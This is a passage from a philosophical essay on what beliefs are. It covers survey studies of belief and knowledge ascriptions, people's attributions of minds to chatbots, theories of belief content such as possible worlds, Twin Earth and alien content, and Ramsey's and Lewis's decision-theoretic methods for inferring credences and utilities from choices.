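| Tim: his wife is having an affair | He is anxious when she is late and imagines her with someone else | He insists, even to himself, that she would never cheat | 87% | 67% |

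Overall, 77% of the answers ascribed knowledge and 41% ascribed belief. This surprised many philosophers, who had thought it obvious that anyone who knows something also believes it. To check whether people avoided "believes" only because "knows" was the stronger and more informative word, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had Kate write 1613, which is false and so can't be something she knows. Only 27% said she believed it.

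Tim and Juliet are the most useful pair for deciding whether "believes" follows what people say or what they do. Some philosophers favour intellectualism, which Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes as the view that belief goes with speech and conscious judgement. On this view, someone whose words and conduct conflict believes what they say. The passers-by didn't use the word this way. Few thought Juliet believed that athletes are just as capable, though she sincerely says so, and two thirds thought Tim believed in the affair he sincerely denies. Action alone doesn't explain their answers either, since Kate writes down the right answer and Ben drives the wrong way, yet more people ascribed the relevant belief to Ben.

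Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that people expect a belief to show fairly consistently in someone's thought and conduct, whereas knowledge only requires that the information be available for use. They take the idea from Ryle, who called "know" a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. Someone may be capable of juggling six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet is capable of acting on what she has learned about athletes, but she doesn't tend to.

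These results fit Lewis's account quite well. People were reluctant to ascribe a belief when many of its usual effects were missing. Their disagreement also fits, because if a cluster of platitudes defines belief, people can differ about which missing effects matter most.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, thought that people had disagreed partly because the question was ambiguous. Kate isn't consciously endorsing the date, but she may still have it stored in her mind, just as people keep their beliefs while they sleep. When Rose and Schaffer instead asked whether Kate still believed it in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it, roughly 60% said that she both knew and believed it. The distinction is fair, and the answers show that people recognise stored information as a kind of state. But Rose and Schaffer had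 told them what to mean by "believe", so the answers don't show that people would ordinarily call that state belief.

### Thick and thin belief

Stored information doesn't explain every case. One of the stories in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013), by Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood, is about Karen, whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She learns in physics class that the earth goes round the sun, and gives that answer in her exam, but privately she still sides with her parents. Nearly half of the participants (46%) said that Karen knows the earth goes round the sun but doesn't believe it. Karen remembers what she learned in class but isn't convinced by it, and Murray and his colleagues proposed that belief requires conviction.

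Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, argue that people use "belief" for two different states. A person has a thin belief if they represent something as true and store it as information. A thick belief also involves emotion or motivation. For example, the believer may be glad that it is true, endorse it openly or act to promote it. In an example from the paper, a politician can explain in detail why a bill to help the poor is important but does nothing to support it on the day of the vote. He has the thin belief that the bill is important, but perhaps not the thick one.

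They tested this on 329 people. Of those who read Karen's original story, 11% said she believed the earth goes round the sun. In a second version, Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, and 61% said she believed it. A third group read the original story but was asked whether Karen thinks so "at least on some level", and 66% said yes. The differences were similar but smaller among 322 people who read about a border collie that barks four times when asked what two plus two is. The figures were 48% for the original story, 66% when the dog also barked the answers to help other dogs, and 70% with the reworded question.

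People are unsurprisingly more willing to say that Karen believes something once she has defended it to her friends, and Buckwalter and colleagues admit that this alone wouldn't show that there are two kinds of belief. The reworded question is better evidence because the story stays the same, but it replaces "believe" with "think" and adds "at least on some level". When they added that phrase to the question about knowledge and asked 64 new people, 80% said that Karen knew, compared with 47% of the people who had answered the plain knowledge question alongside the reworded one about thinking. So the phrase seems to make people more willing to say that someone knows something too, and it could explain much of the rise for belief. People still didn't say yes to everything, since only 28% thought that a student who had picked the right exam answer at random believed it, even "at least on some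 level".

If there are two kinds of belief, Lewis's method can define both. Thin belief has the role of taking in information and making it available, and thick belief also leads someone to assert it, defend it and act on it. It would be harder to define a kind of belief that required a feeling in addition to these effects. Buckwalter and colleagues didn't test for that, since they made the beliefs thicker by adding what Karen told her friends and what the dog did for other dogs, not by adding a feeling on its own.

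### Chatbots

The best-known surveys about chatbots concern consciousness more than belief. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) gave people in the United States a description of consciousness and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. According to Shevlin's summary, about two thirds gave an answer above zero, which would include anyone who thought there was only a one per cent chance.

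In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than 3,000 people across 70 countries. About a third said that they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious, which could include people who believed it only briefly. Respondents seem to have been most impressed by adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, and not by simple statements of empathy. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression influenced people more than apparent knowledge did, and in which the same cue made some people more likely to see consciousness and others less likely.

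These answers don't by themselves show whether people think chatbots have beliefs, because people readily say that a corporation has beliefs but no feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, came closer by asking people to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The list included knowing, planning and deciding, but not believing. Ratings for knowing are a poor substitute, because many people said that Kate and Karen knew things they didn't believe.

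*The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review that offers more direct evidence about belief. The review found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems even when they acknowledge that the systems don't have them. They do so most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they say. Someone could therefore agree on a questionnaire that a chatbot believes it will rain, but say no when asked whether they meant it literally. A survey without the second question would miss this difference.

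Even when people literally attribute beliefs or desires to a chatbot, we may learn more about them than about the chatbot. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users read more understanding into its replies than its workings justified. They also describe Justin Barrett's suggestion that evolution made us too quick to detect agents, because mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is far less dangerous than missing a real one. If that is right, we would be inclined to see beliefs in a fluent chatbot whether or not it had any.

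The surveys can still help test Lewis's hypothesis, which was about what the words mean. How people use a word is good evidence of its meaning, even though they can be wrong about what it applies to. Many people have mistaken iron pyrites for gold, for example. Similarly, if "believes" means what Lewis thought, someone who says, and means literally, that a chatbot believes it will rain is saying that the chatbot has a state with certain causes and effects. We would have to study the chatbot to find out whether it does.

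## Specifying what a belief is about

Once we have found a state in Ana that plays the role of a belief, we still have to say which belief it is. Tom's belief that his tomatoes need water is also a belief, but it leads to quite different behaviour, so we could predict almost nothing from an attribution that left out the content.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) argues that we should describe the contents of all attitudes in one uniform way, even though everyday speech suggests that they are of different kinds. He might expect his cat Bruce, or winter, or fatigue, or to shovel snow, and these seem to be an animal, a season, a state and an activity. His main reason for uniformity is that attitudes affect one another partly according to the logical relations between their contents. If Ana believes that the match is off if it rains, and then comes to believe that it is raining,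 she will usually conclude that the match is off. We can state a general rule about this only if contents are things that can follow from one another, which animals and seasons cannot do.

### One belief stated in three ways

Suppose Ana believes that Tom is at home. We could state the content of her belief using possible worlds, which are complete ways everything could have been. In some of them Tom is at home, and in others he is at the shops or was never born. On this approach, the content of Ana's belief is the set of all worlds where he is at home, and she takes the actual world to be one of them.

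Logical relations then become relations between sets. Let R be the set of worlds in which it is raining and M the set in which the match is off. Ana believes that the match is off if it rains, so she rules out every world in R but not in M. When she learns that it is raining, she also rules out every world outside R. All the remaining worlds are in M, so she believes that the match is off.

Another option is a structured proposition, which has parts, as a sentence does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions. In Bertrand Russell's version, the parts are Tom himself and the property of being at home. In Gottlob Frege's, they are ways of thinking about Tom and being at home. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) similarly describes propositions as structures composed of concepts.

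To see why Frege wanted something finer than Tom himself, suppose Tom sets the crossword in the local paper under the name "Magpie". Ana solves it every week but doesn't know who Magpie is. She believes that Tom is at home, but she doesn't seem to believe that Magpie is. Russell's parts are the same in both cases because Tom is Magpie, but Frege's differ because Ana thinks of him once as her neighbour and once as the crossword setter. Frege's own example was the planet Venus, which the Babylonians knew as both an evening star and a morning star without realising they were the same.

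We could also specify Ana's belief with the sentence "Tom is at home". A French speaker would use a different sentence for the same belief, so we would need to know which sentences translate one another. On Jerry Fodor's view, Ana has the belief because her brain literally contains a sentence, written in a "language of thought", that plays the computational role of a belief.

| How we state the content | What Ana believes | "Tom is at home" and "Magpie is at home" | "2 + 2 = 4" and "123 + 456 = 579" |
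|---|---|---|---|
| Set of possible worlds | The set of worlds in which Tom is at home | Same content | Same content |
| Structure of objects and properties | Tom, combined with the property of being at home | Same content | Different contents |
| Structure of concepts | Ana's concept of Tom, combined with her concept of being at home | Different contents | Different contents |
| Sentence | "Tom is at home" | Different contents | Different contents |

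In the first row, "Magpie" is assumed to be just another name for Tom. If it is instead short for "whoever sets the crossword", the two sets of worlds differ, because someone else could have set the crossword.

### Numbers for temperatures, contents for beliefs

Lewis thought more than one of these descriptions could be right, because he compared propositions to the numbers we give to temperatures. Elliott also finds this comparison in a 1977 letter to Robert Stalnaker.

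Suppose a cup of tea is at 20 °C, a bath is at 40 °C and a pan of boiling water is at 100 °C. The bath is hotter than the tea, and 40 is greater than 20. The gap between the pan and the bath is three times the gap between the bath and the tea, and 60 is three times 20. Relations among the numbers mirror relations among the temperatures, so we can use arithmetic to draw conclusions about the temperatures. In Fahrenheit the numbers are 68, 104 and 212, but they mirror the same relations, since the gaps are 36 and 108, and 108 is three times 36. Once we have chosen a unit and a zero point, every temperature has exactly one number. We use the number 40 to represent the bath's temperature, but the bath itself doesn't contain or represent that number.

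Beliefs also stand in relations to one another, but these relations are causal. Suppose a neuroscientist finds three states in Ana and labels them S, T and U. Rain on the window tends to cause T. S and T together tend to cause U, and U makes her put her football boots back in the cupboard. We could assign S the content that the match is off if it rains, T the content that it is raining, and U the content that the match is off. This assignment is good because the third content follows logically from the first two, just as U results causally from S and T. It also gives T a content that fits its usual cause. The example simplifies by treating Ana's beliefs as separate states.

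If contents work like this, a belief need not contain a sentence, just as a bath need not contain a number. Lewis thought that sentences in the brain were a reasonable guess about neurophysiology, but not something that follows from folk psychology. He also thought that a state's causal role comes first and we choose a content that records it, contrary to the common view that a state has its causal role partly because of the content it represents. Stalnaker agrees that we don't have to begin by finding an inner representation. The mechanisms behind a belief might be spread across many parts of the brain, none of which represents anything by itself.

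This also helps answer Lewis's suggestion that "beliefs" might be a bogus plural if the mind works like a map. Stalnaker replies that we count beliefs by counting the propositions someone believes, not pieces of their brain. A person who relies on a single map can therefore have many beliefs.

Crane (1990) argues in *An Alleged Analogy between Numbers and Propositions* that the analogy fails because the number we assign to a weight depends on a choice of unit, while the proposition we assign to a belief doesn't. A bag of sugar weighs 2.2 pounds or 1 kilogram, and neither number is privileged. Similarly, we can index one belief with an English sentence or a French one. But Crane thinks that a belief in a different proposition would be a different belief. He compares belief to being a son, which is a relation to a particular father and involves no choice of unit. He concludes that belief may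 really be a relation to a proposition, and that we still need to explain how a relation to something abstract could cause Ana to put her boots away.

Crane is right that no conversion rule for propositions is as simple as the one for pounds and kilograms. But his argument depends on each belief having only one correct proposition, which Lewis denied. Lewis thought that we can usefully index the same belief state in more than one way, and that the state probably consists of connections between nerve cells. On that view, these connections move Ana's arms, and the proposition only helps us describe the connections.

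### Bernard in the shadows

Lewis distinguished two schemes for specifying what a belief or desire is about. The coarser one tracks causal roles, using sets of possible worlds or something similar, along with numbers for how probable and how desirable the person takes them to be. The finer and messier one, which we use in ordinary belief reports, also depends on how the person is connected to things around them. Lewis suspected that it was several schemes jumbled together.

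In Elliott's example of the difference, Karl watches Bernard sneak through the shadows but can't make out who it is. In the role-tracking scheme, Karl gives a high probability to the content that the person in front of him is sneaking through the shadows, but not to the content that Bernard is. In the everyday scheme, we can truly say, "Karl believes that Bernard is sneaking through the shadows," because Bernard is the person Karl is looking at.

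The report would help a friend of Bernard's who wanted to know whether anyone had spotted him, but it would be a poor guide to what Karl will do. If Karl would wave to Bernard but hide from a stranger, we should expect Karl to hide.

In Saul Kripke's story, Pierre grows up in France and hears that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London without realising that it is the same city. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis held that it is true to say that Pierre believes that London is pretty, and also true to say that he believes that London is not pretty. But Pierre believes neither of the propositions that the sentences "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty" express. He has only failed to realise that two ways of identifying a city pick out the same one, so we needn't accuse him of a contradiction.

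The separation makes role-tracking contents harder to test. Lewis thought no single formula covers all the ways ordinary reports get their contents, so we can't just ask whether people would accept the matching "that" clause. Most people might agree that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about, but this wouldn't count against the content that predicts Karl's behaviour.

Karl's belief also involves himself, since it is about the person in front of him. Lewis argued that sets of worlds can't capture this. He borrowed John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library. However much Lingens learns about the world, he may still not know that he is Lingens or that he is on the sixth floor. Lewis also imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another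 who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every truth about their world, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

Lewis therefore proposed that the content of a belief is a property the believer ascribes to himself. Lingens needs to ascribe to himself the property of being on the sixth floor. The proposal also covers ordinary beliefs, because believing that a certain glue dissolves in acetone amounts to ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

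### Believing every logical truth

Neither version of Lewis's view distinguishes the two sums in the table. On both versions, Ana believes a proposition if it is true in every possible world that fits everything she believes. Logical truths are true in every possible world, so she believes all of them, including those that nobody has ever thought of. The same applies to mathematical truths if they also hold in every possible world. For a similar reason, she believes everything that follows from her other beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

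Lewis raised the problem himself, using the same two sums, and said he didn't know the right treatment. He set it aside and suggested that readers could take him to be describing imaginary, hyper-rational creatures. Elsewhere he remarked that someone who really was guided by such a rich system of probabilities and utilities might behave much as we do, apart from a "supernatural prowess at logic". This defence is reasonable when we want to predict whether Ana will take her umbrella, but it doesn't help us predict how she will do in a mathematics exam.

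We can make the model more realistic by dividing a person's beliefs into fragments. Ana may know that the shop closes at five on Sundays and that today is Sunday, but still set off for it at half past five. We could say that one fragment of her beliefs contains the closing time and another contains the day of the week, and that she hasn't put them together. This explains why she misses a consequence of what she believes. But it doesn't explain how she can fail to believe a logical truth, since each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, and a logical truth holds in every possible world.

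Another reply, which Stalnaker has defended, is that ignorance of mathematics is partly ignorance about words. On this view, a child who learns that 123 + 456 = 579 learns that this string of symbols expresses a truth, which it might not have done if people had used the symbols differently. But the child may already know what every symbol means and how to add. These facts imply that the string is true, so we would have to appeal to fragments again to explain why the child hasn't worked it out.

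Structured propositions and sentences avoid the problem because they give the two sums different contents. But they lose a useful feature of sets, whose overlap showed us what Ana would conclude in the example about the match. If we use sentences instead, we need a separate account of which conclusions she will actually draw. Sentences may also distinguish too much, since we wouldn't usually say that "it is wet and windy" and "it is windy and wet" express two different beliefs. If contents are indices, we can use coarse ones to explain why someone takes an umbrella and finer ones to explain exam results.

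### Water on Twin Earth

All these ways of stating contents face another difficulty. In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Suppose that Oscar lives on Earth and has a perfect duplicate on Twin Earth (ignoring that human bodies are mostly water). Both look at the sea and say, "There is water in the ocean." As Chalmers explains, many philosophers conclude that Oscar believes there is H2O in the ocean, while his twin does not. On this view, the twins' beliefs have different contents even though their internal states are the same. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings.

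Whether this is a problem for defining belief by its role depends on where we think the role begins. The twins' states have the same role if it begins at the skin, but different roles if it includes outside causes, because H2O causes Oscar's beliefs and XYZ causes his twin's. A functionalist can naturally accept the wider role, since the platitudes of folk psychology mention rain and forecasts, not patterns of light on the retina.

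Lewis allowed for wide content, which depends on a person's surroundings, in the scheme behind everyday reports of belief. But he also wanted narrow content, which duplicates share. For example, Oscar and his twin might both believe that the clear, drinkable stuff around them fills the ocean. In a thought experiment of Davidson's, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, an exact physical copy of a living person. Lewis thought it was obvious that we share beliefs with our duplicates, even with Swampman.

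Stalnaker doubts that we need narrow content to explain why Oscar and his twin share beliefs. He thinks they share them because their surroundings have features in common. We may treat Swampman as one of us by courtesy, but then the beliefs and desires we attribute to him have wide contents. For example, we say that he wants water when he is thirsty.

Stalnaker also uses Lewis's own theory against him. Lewis held that a state's content depends on its typical role in members of the person's kind, so he could claim that duplicates share narrow content only if they also belong to the same kind and live under the same laws of nature. Once content depends on what is normal for other people, Stalnaker sees little reason to deny that it can also depend on lakes and oceans.

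His other objection concerns communication. In Lewis's account of language, names get their narrow contents from descriptions, and those descriptions depend on the speaker's whole theory of the world. If two people have different theories, nearly everything they say will differ in narrow content, even when both are talking about Aristotle. Lewis could reply that the wide contents still match, but if wide contents explain how people understand each other, it is less clear what purpose narrow contents serve.

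They do seem to have one use, which is predicting behavior. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth while he slept, he would wake up thirsty and drink from the tap. We can predict this without knowing the chemistry of either liquid. We would have to look at his surroundings to decide whether his beliefs about the liquid are true.

Chalmers suggests that an interpreter of a computer system could likewise include facts about the system's environment, use only narrow contents, or combine the two. When those facts are missing, a description such as "the clear liquid around here" will often explain the system's behaviour about as well as "water" would.

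### Contents we may have no words for

So far we could put every content into English, at least roughly, but some states are harder to describe this way. A mouse's brain contains something like a map of the places the mouse has visited. The map can be accurate or inaccurate, but it isn't built like a sentence. We might describe its content more faithfully with a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds.

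Chalmers proposes that we count such states as generalised propositional attitudes. Their content doesn't have to resemble the meaning of a sentence, and the attitude doesn't have to be an ordinary one such as belief or desire. Even a thermostat plausibly has such attitudes, because it represents the temperature as, say, 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. The robot with two switches would presumably qualify too. Chalmers wants to explain what AI systems do without first settling whether they have minds. But we can infer very little from a system's generalised attitudes about whether it believes anything in the ordinary sense.

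We might be unable to state some contents. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine that people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic data and much else, and finds a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might turn out to be a known disease, but it might also match none of our categories, in which case they would call the content alien. In a more extreme case, a system designs its own maps, changing the geometry and mixing spatial with political relations, until we can't recognise them as maps.

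Even if a system prints "Lucie is high risk" in fluent English, we need a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning, because the models lack the intentions that meaning requires.

The evidence for alien content in real systems is weak. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 tried to describe what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". Another seemed to respond to truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the neurons had descriptions that explained much of their behaviour. Cappelen and Dever say that this doesn't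 straightforwardly show alien content, because a neuron may help represent several familiar things, or GPT-4 may have described it badly.

The measurement analogy makes alien content less mysterious. We don't have a separate word for each temperature, but we can index temperatures with numbers. Similarly, we could index the unknown factor with the set of cases in which the system detects it, and then study what the system does in those cases. Cappelen and Dever suggest two other approaches. We might find a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one, much as "I am in pain" corresponds to "ouch" without meaning the same thing. Or we might add a word to our language, such as "gloobish", for whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes. Adding the word is easy, but until we learn more about the feature, we won't know what to look for when we say that the system has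 found something gloobish in the town.

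## Working out beliefs and desires from choices

Even after we decide what sort of thing a content is, we need evidence about Ana to decide which contents to assign to her states. The most obvious evidence is what she chooses to do. But each choice depends on both what she believes and what she wants, so we have to work out two unknowns from one fact.

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for something Ana is sure is false to 1 for something she is sure is true. A utility is a number for how strongly she desires an outcome compared with others. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that lowers Ana's utility by 1 unit, that a soaking would lower it by k units, and that the umbrella always keeps her dry. If her credence in rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of p × k, the loss from a soaking weighted by how likely she thinks it is. She will carry the umbrella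 if p × k is more than 1.

This morning she carries it. She may think rain is unlikely but dread getting wet (p = 0.2, k = 10), or she may expect rain but not much mind getting wet (p = 0.8, k = 2.5). The product is 2 either way, so both explanations fit her choice equally well. Giving her a heavier umbrella wouldn't show which is right, because both predict that she will carry an umbrella if the inconvenience of carrying it is less than 2 and leave it behind if it is more.

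### Ramsey's gambles

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two unknowns, how strongly a person believes something and how much she wants something. In the simplest version, we offer Ana a choice between two free tickets. One wins a prize if it rains today. The other wins the same prize if someone draws a red ball from a bag in which half the balls are red. If p is the probability she gives to rain and v is what the prize is worth to her, the rain ticket is worth p × v and the other ticket is worth 0.5 × v. She will choose the rain ticket if p is more than 0.5 and the other ticket if p is less, however much she wants the prize.

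So the Ana who dreads getting wet takes the draw, and the Ana who expects rain takes the rain ticket. We can get a more exact answer by varying the number of red balls. If she is indifferent between the tickets when two balls out of ten are red, her credence in rain is 0.2. We already know she will put up with an umbrella whose disutility is as high as 2, so a soaking must have a disutility of 10.

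This assumes that Ana trusts us about what is in the bag. If she suspects that we have hidden some of the red balls, her credence in drawing one isn't 0.5. Ramsey therefore needed a way to tell, from her preferences alone, that she gives something an even chance. Suppose she would rather have a concert ticket than a book. We offer her a choice between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives her the ticket on heads and the book on tails, and the second does the reverse. If she thought heads was more likely, she would prefer the first bet. If she has no preference between them, her credence in heads must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derives the number in the same way.

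Ramsey left the rest of the procedure sketchy, but Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs it. Applied to Ana, it goes like this:

1. Find out how she ranks various outcomes, and gambles on those outcomes.
2. Use the swapping test to find something she gives an even chance, such as the coin landing heads.
3. Use the coin to compare gaps in utility. If she is indifferent between the book for certain and a gamble that gives her the concert on heads and nothing on tails, the book is exactly halfway between nothing and the concert.
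4. Give nothing the number 0 and the concert the number 1, so that the book gets 0.5. Keep dividing the gaps in half until every outcome has a number. As with temperature, we are free to choose the zero and the unit.
5. Use these utilities to measure her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain outcome M and a gamble that gives her W if it rains and L if it doesn't. Then her credence in rain is (u(M) − u(L)) / (u(W) − u(L)), where u(M) is the utility of M, and so on.

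For example, suppose the concert has a utility of 1 for Ana, a cup of coffee 0.2, and nothing 0. If she is indifferent between the coffee and a gamble that gives her the concert if it rains and nothing otherwise, her credence in rain is (0.2 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 0.2.

Godfrey-Smith thinks Ramsey made real progress on the difficulty that had troubled Ryle and Armstrong, which is that no belief has a typical effect on behaviour. Once we allow for degrees of belief and consider a person's beliefs and desires together, small differences in what she does become informative. For instance, it might matter whether a traveller would go 100 or 120 yards out of her way to ask for directions. But Ramsey didn't reduce the mind to behaviour, because he relied on dispositions to choose between large imaginary scenarios.

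He also had to assume that people at least roughly maximise expected utility. He knew this was false in general but defended it as a useful approximation, especially for deliberate choices. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which engineers still use. By 1929 he was more cautious. In a note called *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped interpreting these probabilities psychologically and instead took them to express a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

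### A prize that is worth more in the rain

The comparison of tickets works only if the prize is worth the same to Ana whatever the weather. Suppose the prize is a taxi ride home this evening, which is worth 10 to her if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Her credence in rain is 0.2, so the rain ticket is worth 0.2 × 10, or 2. The draw gives her an even chance of the ride whether or not it rains, so it is worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2), or 1.8. She chooses the rain ticket, and we wrongly conclude that she thinks it will probably rain.

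If Ana's credence in rain is p, and the prize is worth r to her in the rain and d in the dry, she prefers the rain ticket whenever p × r is more than (1 − p) × d. If p is 0.2, she prefers it when r is more than four times d. Ana may also dislike rain in itself, but that doesn't matter here because rain is equally likely whichever ticket she takes. The mistake arises because the weather changes the value of the prize. In Elliott's example, someone wins either a puppy or a kitten depending on whether puppies spread disease and kittens don't, which also affects how much anyone would want to win the puppy.

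To avoid this problem, Ramsey built his scale of utilities using only gambles on what he called ethically neutral propositions, whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the person values anything else. The coin landing heads is presumably ethically neutral for Ana. Rain isn't, but once we have the scale we can still measure her credence in rain, as long as we include the weather in each outcome's description. Let W be a taxi ride on a rainy evening, with a utility of 10, and L a dry evening with no taxi, with a utility of 0. If the gamble is worth as much to her as an outcome with a utility of 2, her credence in rain is 2/10, which is correct.

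But to find the utilities of W and L, we would have to offer Ana a rainy evening with a taxi if the coin lands heads and a dry evening without one if it lands tails. Nobody can make such an offer, so Ramsey imagined that we had "the power of the Almighty" and could persuade our subject of it. Richard Jeffrey objected that persuading her would change the beliefs we were trying to measure. If Ana thinks that we control the weather, she will no longer have the credence in rain that she had at breakfast. Richard Bradley suggested asking her instead to choose as if the offers were genuine. This is more practical, but it works only if she understands what we are asking.

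Philosophers have also doubted that any proposition is ethically neutral. Jordan Howard Sobel used the example of whether the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head is even. Hardly anyone cares, but someone who had bet money on it would. Elliott replies that on Ramsey's definition we compare two possible worlds that differ only in the number of hairs, so the bet has to pay the same in both. But this definition depends on logical atomism, the theory that the world is made up of elementary facts, any of which could have been different while the others stayed the same. Few philosophers now accept that theory, so Elliott proves new theorems in Ramsey's style that don't need neutral propositions.

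### Lewis's principle of fit

Ramsey examined how someone would choose among many gambles at one time, while Lewis was more interested in what the person would do after learning different things. Lewis (1974) gave an early version of the idea in *Radical Interpretation*, where he imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. One of his rules, the Rationalization Principle, was that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, we should ascribe to him beliefs and desires according to which it is good for his arm to go up then.

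Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) gave a more exact version, in which an interpretation consists of two functions, C and V. C assigns each possible world a probability and represents how the person is disposed to form beliefs in response to evidence. V assigns each world a utility and represents the person's basic values.

When the person receives evidence E, the probability of each proposition X changes to

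C(X | E) = C(X and E) / C(E).

In other words, the person rules out every world where E is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. The expected utility of behaviour B after evidence E is then

V(B | E) = the sum, over all worlds w, of C(w | B and E) × V(w).

C and V fit the person if, for every possible course of evidence E, E would put the person in a state that causes some behaviour B, and no alternative B* has a V(B* | E) higher than V(B | E). The same C and V have to meet this condition for all the evidence the person might receive, not only the evidence they actually receive.

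This helps with Ana's umbrella. Suppose that on another morning she leaves it at home, and it starts to rain when she is halfway down the street. She is now certain of rain, and going back for the umbrella would lower her utility by 5. If a soaking would lower it by 10, she goes back. If a soaking would lower it by only 2.5, she keeps walking. The two explanations of this morning's choice therefore predict different actions in the street, and at most one of them can fit what she does.

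What someone would do in situations that never arise also counts. In Elliott's example, Karl is afraid of clowns because he is in a state that would make him run from red noses and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town. Suppose Ana has just heard a forecast of rain. To interpret her current state, we should also consider what she would have done if she had seen a clear sky instead, because one pair of functions has to cover both cases. Anandi Hattiangadi compares Lewis's theory to an election in which one voter judges Karl's beliefs against his evidence and another judges his beliefs and desires against his behaviour. Elliott objects that neither voter would consider what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different.

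Lewis called the simplifications in his principle "dire". The principle leaves out intentions, changes in a person's basic values and limits on people's ability to reason. He also argued that even perverse interpretations could satisfy it, so he added presumptions about which beliefs and desires are reasonable.

### Two readings of the same preferences

Ramsey's method and Lewis's principle both use decision theory, the mathematical study of how choices depend on beliefs and desires. A representation theorem in decision theory shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, then there is a credence function and a utility function that would produce exactly those preferences in someone who maximised expected utility. If there were only one such pair, we could work out what Ana believes and wants from her preferences alone.

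In 1966 Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that philosophers have discussed most in this connection, for a decision theory that Jeffrey had published the year before. In Jeffrey's theory, Ana ranks propositions instead of gambles, according to how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable she thinks each way is. So the news that it will be wet or windy can't be worse than both the news that it will be wet and the news that it will be windy but dry. A proposition that is certain to be true isn't news, so its utility is 0.

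The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem guarantees that any preferences that satisfy its axioms fit at least one pair of functions. Usually they fit many. The table gives two pairs that would lead Ana to make the same choices.

| Proposition | Credence, first pair | Utility, first pair | Credence, second pair | Utility, second pair | Credence × utility, both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.625 | −0.25 |
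| It stays dry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
| Ana takes her umbrella | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| Ana leaves it at home | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.49 | −0.051 | −0.025 |

Both pairs put the four propositions in the same order. Dry weather comes first, then taking the umbrella, then leaving it, then rain. (Ana has credences about her own actions because Jeffrey's theory treats them as propositions like any others.)

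We get the second pair from the first by multiplying each proposition's credence by 1 + 0.4u, where u is its utility in the first pair, and dividing its utility by the same number. For rain, this multiplier is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, which turns the credence of 0.5 into 0.4 and the utility of −0.5 into −0.625. The product of credence and utility stays the same, and so does the order of the utilities, as long as none is so low that the multiplier becomes zero or negative. We can get more pairs by replacing 0.4 with other numbers, positive or negative. No such number works only if Ana's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then some proposition will always make the multiplier negative. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, think it is psychologically doubtful that people's preferences are unbounded like this. It would also be odd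 to make unbounded preferences a condition of having beliefs at all.

Davidson compared the different ways of interpreting someone to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which always give the same answer about which of two things is hotter. The difference between the two pairs in the table matters more, because Ana thinks dry weather is more likely than rain according to one pair but not the other.

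Ramsey's method avoids this problem because it lets us combine any outcome with any condition. In Jeffrey's theory, Ana can compare the news that it will rain with the news that it will stay dry, but we never offer her a bet on rain and a bet on a coin toss with the same prize. We therefore don't need the power to attach any outcome to any condition, but we learn less about Ana.

### Davidson's uninterpreted sentences

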